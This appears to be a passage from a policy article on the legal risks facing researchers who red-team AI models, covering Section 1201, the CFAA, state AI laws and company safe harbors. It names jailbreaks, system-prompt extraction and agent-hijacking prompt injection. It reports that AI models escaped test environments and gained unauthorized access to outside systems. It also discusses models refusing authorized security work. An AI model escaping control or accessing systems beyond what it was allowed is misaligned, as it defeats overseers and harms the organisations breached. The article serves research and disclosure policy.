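The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that must give its views in these proceedings, disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. In its letter of September 24, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), NTIA accepted that new accounts and rate limits fall outside Section 1201. But according to the Register, it thought that using prompts to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer wrote, would be circumvention, because the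 developer trained the model to withhold those instructions. NTIA supported an exemption and gave more weight than Perlmutter did to researchers' statements that the law deterred them.

NTIA also asked her, if she refused the proposed exemption, to read the existing security exemption as covering some trustworthiness research, on the theory that biased output might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand the existing exemption. That reading would have helped little anyway, because the exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorization.

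Perlmutter had another concern about NTIA's proposal to drop the authorization requirement. Earlier exemptions covered works and devices that people already had lawful access to, but this one would have applied mainly to other people's servers. Every query to those servers costs the company running them money, and she thought heavy use might affect free or cheap services for other users.

The result is mostly good for the researcher with the paid chatbot account. Prompting for forbidden text and opening a second account after a ban probably do not violate Section 1201. The second account could still put her at serious risk under the CFAA, because liability under that law depends on whether the owner had told her to stay out, while liability under Section 1201 depends on how she got in. The two agencies disagreed about cases like getting the chatbot to recite its hidden instructions. The Register's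 reasoning does not help her if she guesses an employee's password.

### A partial win

The Librarian accepted the recommendation, and the final rule, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), took effect on October 28, 2024. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* credited the ruling with reducing legal risk, though it did not give supporters the full protection they wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasons for the refusal "actually good news" because the Office had clarified that common techniques such as jailbreak prompts do not by themselves violate Section 1201.

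An exemption might even have made things worse for some researchers. Perlmutter noted that it could imply that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law, when they probably were not. Her general counsel, Suzanne Wilson, stressed in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* that the Office was not judging the research itself, which "simply was not within the scope of 1201".

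But the Center's summary is more definite than what Perlmutter wrote. She found that the conduct "does not appear" to implicate Section 1201, and she based that finding on a record with little technical detail. An exemption would have been a regulation that researchers could rely on in court. Her opinion may persuade a judge, but a judge hearing an AI company's lawsuit could read the statute differently, particularly if the company described its safeguards better than the exemption's supporters had. The finding also does not cover techniques that nobody described to the Office, such as decrypting the model inside a phone app.

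Companies have since sued under Section 1201 over automated collection of web pages. Google sued over the scraping of its search results, and Reddit sued the scraping company SerpAPI and the AI search company Perplexity over Reddit material taken from Google. A judge dismissed Google's case in July 2026 but allowed Google to file again, according to a post on Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page. In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, written for EFF that October, Stoltz (2026) argued that Reddit's suit threatens research that depends on analysing the open web. Neither case is about testing AI models, but large-scale tests of chatbots also use automated queries, and a ruling that barriers against automated traffic count as access controls would weaken the Register's view of rate limits.

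### The next round of exemptions

Perlmutter invited the supporters to try again if they could show that Section 1201 was the obstacle, and suggested that Congress or other agencies might act. Petitions for the next round, which covers exemptions from October 2027 to October 2030, were due on August 24, 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes on October 28, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office's overview names only one class, software repair, so it does not show whether anyone has petitioned again for AI research. Supporters of each class have until December 7 to file evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027.

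The exemption for security research looks likely to be renewed. Disclose.io's newsletter on vulnerability disclosure policy, *Policy Pulse* (2026), reports four petitions to renew it, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Renewal would keep the existing wording, including the conditions that make the exemption a poor fit for chatbots.

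### State AI laws

State legislatures have meanwhile passed laws regulating the developers of the most powerful AI models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills from seven states in August. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills typically require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. None of the ten creates an offence that researchers could commit or a safe harbor for them.

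Unlike the kind of safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, the one Disclose.io had in mind would protect people who use an AI model as a tool to test another system with its owner's permission, for example by having the model sort the results of a network scan. The model may refuse to help them. Developers must now plan for the risk that their models assist in a cyberattack, and most of the bills give them no reason to check whether a user has permission. A bill pending in Michigan covers any attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which on its face does not distinguish a criminal from a hired tester. California's law and those modelled on it are narrower because they cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, though that could still describe an automated scanner on an authorized job.

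Disclose.io itself raises the objection that these laws concern catastrophes, which California and the states that followed it define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No ordinary security test causes nearly that much harm. Disclose.io answers that developers cannot wait to see how much damage a request will do, so they restrict any capability that could in theory lead to a catastrophe. This is a reasonable prediction about how compliance departments behave, but Disclose.io labels it an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing requests for offensive hacking before any of the bills existed. The laws may give companies a better excuse for refusals they would have made anyway.

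Connecticut's law comes closest to addressing the problem. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that also impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. A test that the system's owner has approved is therefore not a cyberattack, and the developer does not have to plan for it as one. But the developer can still refuse the request or suspend the user.

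The definition is less helpful to people who test the AI model itself, because they often have no authorization. The chatbot researcher would probably fall outside it anyway, because her prompts don't change the company's data or systems. She could still look suspicious, because someone who asks a model for malware to see whether it will comply sends the same words as someone who wants the malware.

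### Congress and other countries

The first response in Congress to the hacking abilities of new models was a proposed ban. In July 2026 Anthropic's models escaped from test environments and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organisations, and on September 1 OpenAI gave its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra the highest risk rating for cyber capability. Two days later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. *Policy Pulse* warned that bills based on definitions of "dangerous capability" have tended to cover the tools that researchers use to find flaws. The CSET–Stanford report had raised a similar concern that a new crime of AI hacking would be too broad.

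Other countries have been considering protections for security research in general. Latvia's Ministry of Defence took comments until August 28, 2026 on a safe harbor for researchers in the country's cybersecurity law, as *Policy Pulse* noted that month.

Britain is at an earlier stage. Its Computer Misuse Act is the counterpart of the CFAA, and campaigners want a statutory defence for good-faith research. A June issue of *Policy Pulse* reported that the defence under discussion would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers. In the House of Lords, Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers have signed Amendment 164 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would only require the government to report within 12 months on whether security researchers, vulnerability testers and threat-intelligence practitioners need a defence. That list does not include people who test AI models for bias or harmful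 output, unless "vulnerability" is read broadly enough to cover a model's output. The committee had not reached the amendment by September 3, with one sitting left.

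## What AI companies promise researchers

OpenAI widened its legal safe harbor in response to the draft by Longpre and colleagues, adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to the work covered. The scope of the new wording was unclear. "Academic" could exclude an independent artist such as Southen, and a journalist's test for racial bias might fit neither phrase.

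OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, last updated on November 20, 2025, makes no promise about lawsuits. The version on OpenAI's website in June 2026 invited reports of security flaws and referred readers to a separate bug bounty page for the detailed rules, where a researcher would have to look for any such promise.

Klyman and colleagues found in their February 2025 brief that company policies often discouraged outside evaluation of AI systems, and that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for it. Companies have since offered to pay for reports of more kinds of AI flaws, but that doesn't necessarily protect more researchers.

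### From security bugs to model behaviour

In their first AI bounties, companies treated models like any other software that might leak data. Meta opened its generative AI features to bounty hunters in 2023 and gave more detail on language models the following year, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). In its rules as of April 2026, Meta asks for reports of privacy and security flaws in those models, such as ways to extract training data.

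Google also extended its rewards to AI in 2023. That October, Google (2023) published guidance that excluded harmful answers already available online. It also excluded output that appeared to be copyrighted, for which the company had a separate reporting channel, so Southen's film stills would not have qualified for a reward.

Google announced a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000. It pays for attacks that alter a victim's account, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters, but not for prompt injections, jailbreaks or alignment issues on their own. Google appears to have narrowed what it accepts. *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, a comparison published in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had listed "prompt attacks" among the discoveries Google accepted. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up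 to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google's explanation that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems. Google asked people to report those through its products instead.

OpenAI has gone furthest in covering model behaviour. On March 25, 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for serious risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). For example, the programme accepts reports of text that lets an attacker hijack a user's AI agent and make it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of ways to evade account bans, but payment for such a report does not by itself restore a banned researcher's access.

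Jailbreaks are out of scope here too. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw could therefore fail to qualify if fixing it would require retraining the model.

### What the standing policies promise

The table compares rules open to any eligible researcher. "Not stated" means the documents named at the top of the column contain no such promise. OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, have further rules on separate bounty pages.

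| | OpenAI: disclosure policy (June 2026), safety bounty (March 2026) | Anthropic: bug bounty (May 2026) | Google: general reward rules (February 2025), AI programme (October 2025) | Meta: bug bounty (April and May 2026) | xAI: security contact file (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers model behaviour? | Some, but not jailbreaks | No; takes jailbreak reports by email | Not jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment issues | Only privacy and security flaws | Takes reports by email |
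| Promises no CFAA or DMCA claim? | Not stated | Promises no legal action of any kind | Not stated | Yes, both | Not stated |
| Waives terms of service? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for security research | Not stated |
| Who decides good faith? | Not stated | Anthropic | Not stated | Meta | Not stated |
| Protects accounts? | Not stated | Not stated | No guarantee of restoration | Not stated | Not stated |
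| Appeal for suspended testers? | Not stated | Not stated | Can request restoration | Not stated | Not stated |

Meta comes closest to the legal wording that Longpre and colleagues drafted. In its *Terms & conditions*, Meta declares that security testing of the listed products is authorized under the CFAA, and it waives any conflicting terms of service for that purpose. If Meta decides that a researcher has complied, it will not sue her under the CFAA or the DMCA, or complain to the police. If someone else sues her, Meta will make known that it authorized her work.

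Meta's promise not to sue depends on its "sole discretion", but its declaration of authorization does not mention this condition. A researcher whom Meta sued could therefore argue that she had followed the rules and was authorized, even if Meta had concluded otherwise. The argument would help her only if she had been testing security, which would include trying to extract training data but probably not trying to get racist hiring advice.

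Anthropic promises not to pursue "any legal action" over qualifying research, which would include a contract claim, but it does not declare the research authorized or waive its terms of service. It also keeps "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, the same wording that Longpre and colleagues objected to in 2024.

Anthropic also treats jailbreaks differently from security flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated on February 14, 2025, excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models, but Anthropic asks people there to email it about jailbreaks. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic moved its HackerOne disclosure programme into its bug bounty on the same platform. The bounty rules of that date also exclude jailbreaks and harmful output and give an email address for reporting them.

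A chatbot researcher could reasonably read that invitation as a sign that Anthropic does not object to her work, and it might help her argue that she had permission. But the safe harbor applies to research done "in accordance with this Policy", and the policy excludes jailbreaks, so it is a poor basis for claiming protection for one. xAI makes a similar division in its security file, under which jailbreaks and prompt injections go to a safety team by email and ordinary bugs go to HackerOne. Under the file's terms, bounty hunters take part at their own risk and can recover no more than $200 in damages from xAI.

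Meta and Anthropic tie legal protection to the rules of their bounties, so their decisions about what to pay for also affect who is safe from a lawsuit. A company may have good reasons not to pay for jailbreaks, because they are easy to vary and it could receive hundreds of reports of the same weakness. But those reasons don't justify keeping the right to sue the people who send the reports.

Some of the conditions also depend on unsettled legal questions. Anthropic requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws "at all times", and under Google's general rules, as they stood in February 2025, testing "must not violate any law". A promise with such a condition is little help to a researcher who wants a safe harbor because she cannot tell whether a prompt injection breaks the CFAA. Meta's version is more useful because it forbids only intentional violations and gives authorization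 under the CFAA.

The rules on publication leave companies considerable control. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal a flaw until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline for giving permission, whereas the 2024 proposal usually allowed publication after 90 days. Meta asks for "reasonable time" to investigate and fix the problem. Anthropic says it will never restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Its 2025 policy asks them to send a separate report to each company affected, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on many models has to coordinate the reports.

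### Bounties and access by invitation

Companies pay well for some jailbreaks in programmes where they choose the testers. In 2024, Anthropic expanded its invitation-only bounty for safety flaws from its released models to a safety system it had not yet deployed. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many topics, in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the 2025 round, which raised the maximum to $25,000 and gave participants early access to new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

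OpenAI runs private campaigns of the same kind, including one on biological risks in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It also has a network of outside red teamers. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, reports that OpenAI vets the members, commissions the work and decides who does it, and that some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate access programme for work on safety and misuse.

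Vetting researchers makes the most sense for tests that might produce instructions for a weapon, because the company learns more about a user from an application than from her account. A participant also knows that the company wants the particular test she is running.

In invitation-based testing programmes, the company chooses the subject, the dates and usually the version of the model. Someone who happens to notice a problem with a released chatbot is not part of such a programme, and an artist is unlikely to be invited to show that an image generator copies films. These programmes give clear permission to a small number of people, while everyone else must rely on the company's standing policies.

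### HackerOne's model promise

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne had asked the Justice Department to explain how the department's 2022 charging policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", and HackerOne wanted companies to protect the research it may not cover.

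HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* borrows much of the Justice Department's definition of good faith but changes it in two useful ways. It protects the search for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so a researcher doesn't have to prove that a chatbot's bad answer is a security flaw. It also drops the word "solely", so mixed motives are less likely to disqualify a researcher.

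The definition still requires the researcher to use the results mainly for the security or safety of the AI system or "those who use" it. A test of a model that screens housing applicants might not clearly qualify, because the landlord is the user and the applicants are the people at risk. Southen's near-copies of film stills might be an unintended outcome, but they mostly harm film studios and artists. A company could read "safety" broadly to protect such work, but the text does not require it to.

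An adopting company treats qualifying research as authorized and makes three promises:

- It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from terms of service and usage policies that would interfere with it.
- It will not sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing technical protections on the system.
- If somebody else takes legal action, it will, at the researcher's request, take steps to make known that she acted in good faith.

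The promises cover research reported to the company while its programme is active. The statement gives examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith: withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, or copying a system to build a competitor. It covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a bank adopts the statement for a customer-service chatbot built on another developer's model, the bank's promise not to sue does not bind that developer.

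HackerOne's guidance for customers goes further than the statement itself. Under the guidance, a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and the two sides should turn to accepted best practice if they cannot agree. The company also may not withdraw protection retroactively. These are the right principles, and they directly address the problem of companies having sole discretion. But the short statement researchers see does not include them, and the guidance names no independent person to settle disputes.

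The statement also does not include a technical safe harbor. A suspended researcher could make a good argument that the usage policy exemption waived the rule she was punished for breaking. But she would have to persuade the same company that suspended her, with no deadline for its decision and no right of appeal.

HackerOne offers its AI safe harbor through the bounty and testing programmes it sells, so it benefits if more companies invite AI testing. It tells customers in its guidance that researchers may favour programmes displaying the safe-harbor badge. New programmes receive its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default, but customers have to select the AI version. Adopting the AI version does not change which of a company's systems are in scope.

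The launch announcement named Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but did not name any AI developer as an adopter of the new text. The AI safe harbor field was blank in the May 7, 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty on HackerOne.

HackerOne says it followed recommendations including those in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. A shared text helps researchers who test several companies' models, because they can learn one set of conditions, but those companies may still not accept the same report or agree on a publication date.

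### The European code of practice

Companies can change their own policies, and Anthropic expressly reserves the right to do so at any time. A commitment overseen by a regulator would be harder to drop unnoticed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security. Marietje Schaake, who signed the 2024 open letter, chaired one of the working groups behind the code. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way for developers to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

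Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which makes the most explicit legal promise to security researchers, refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can withdraw at any time, which makes the code a weaker guarantee than a statute.

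### Suspensions and enforcement

In his October 2024 talk, Longpre said that researchers had lost access to their accounts "in many companies and cases". He was summarizing the problem and gave no count, so his remark adds little to the evidence from the Midjourney case and the unnamed suspensions in the 2024 paper.

The companies' own figures mostly describe successful reports. Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Meta received nearly 10,000 reports across all its products in 2024 and paid for almost 600. These payments show that outsiders can test large companies' systems and get paid, but the figures don't count any testers who lost an account while testing or decided not to start.

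The FAQ in Google's general rules includes a question from a tester whose account Google has disabled, which suggests that this happens often enough to need a standard answer. Google recommends creating a separate account before testing, because it cannot guarantee that it will restore a disabled one. A tester who used a personal account can ask Google to restore it.

That advice protects a researcher's email and photographs, but if Google closes the test account halfway through a study, she may lose the access she needs to finish it. Anthropic and xAI ask bounty hunters to use email addresses issued by HackerOne, which could help the companies recognise a tester before they suspend her. Neither company promises in its published bounty instructions to check for these addresses.
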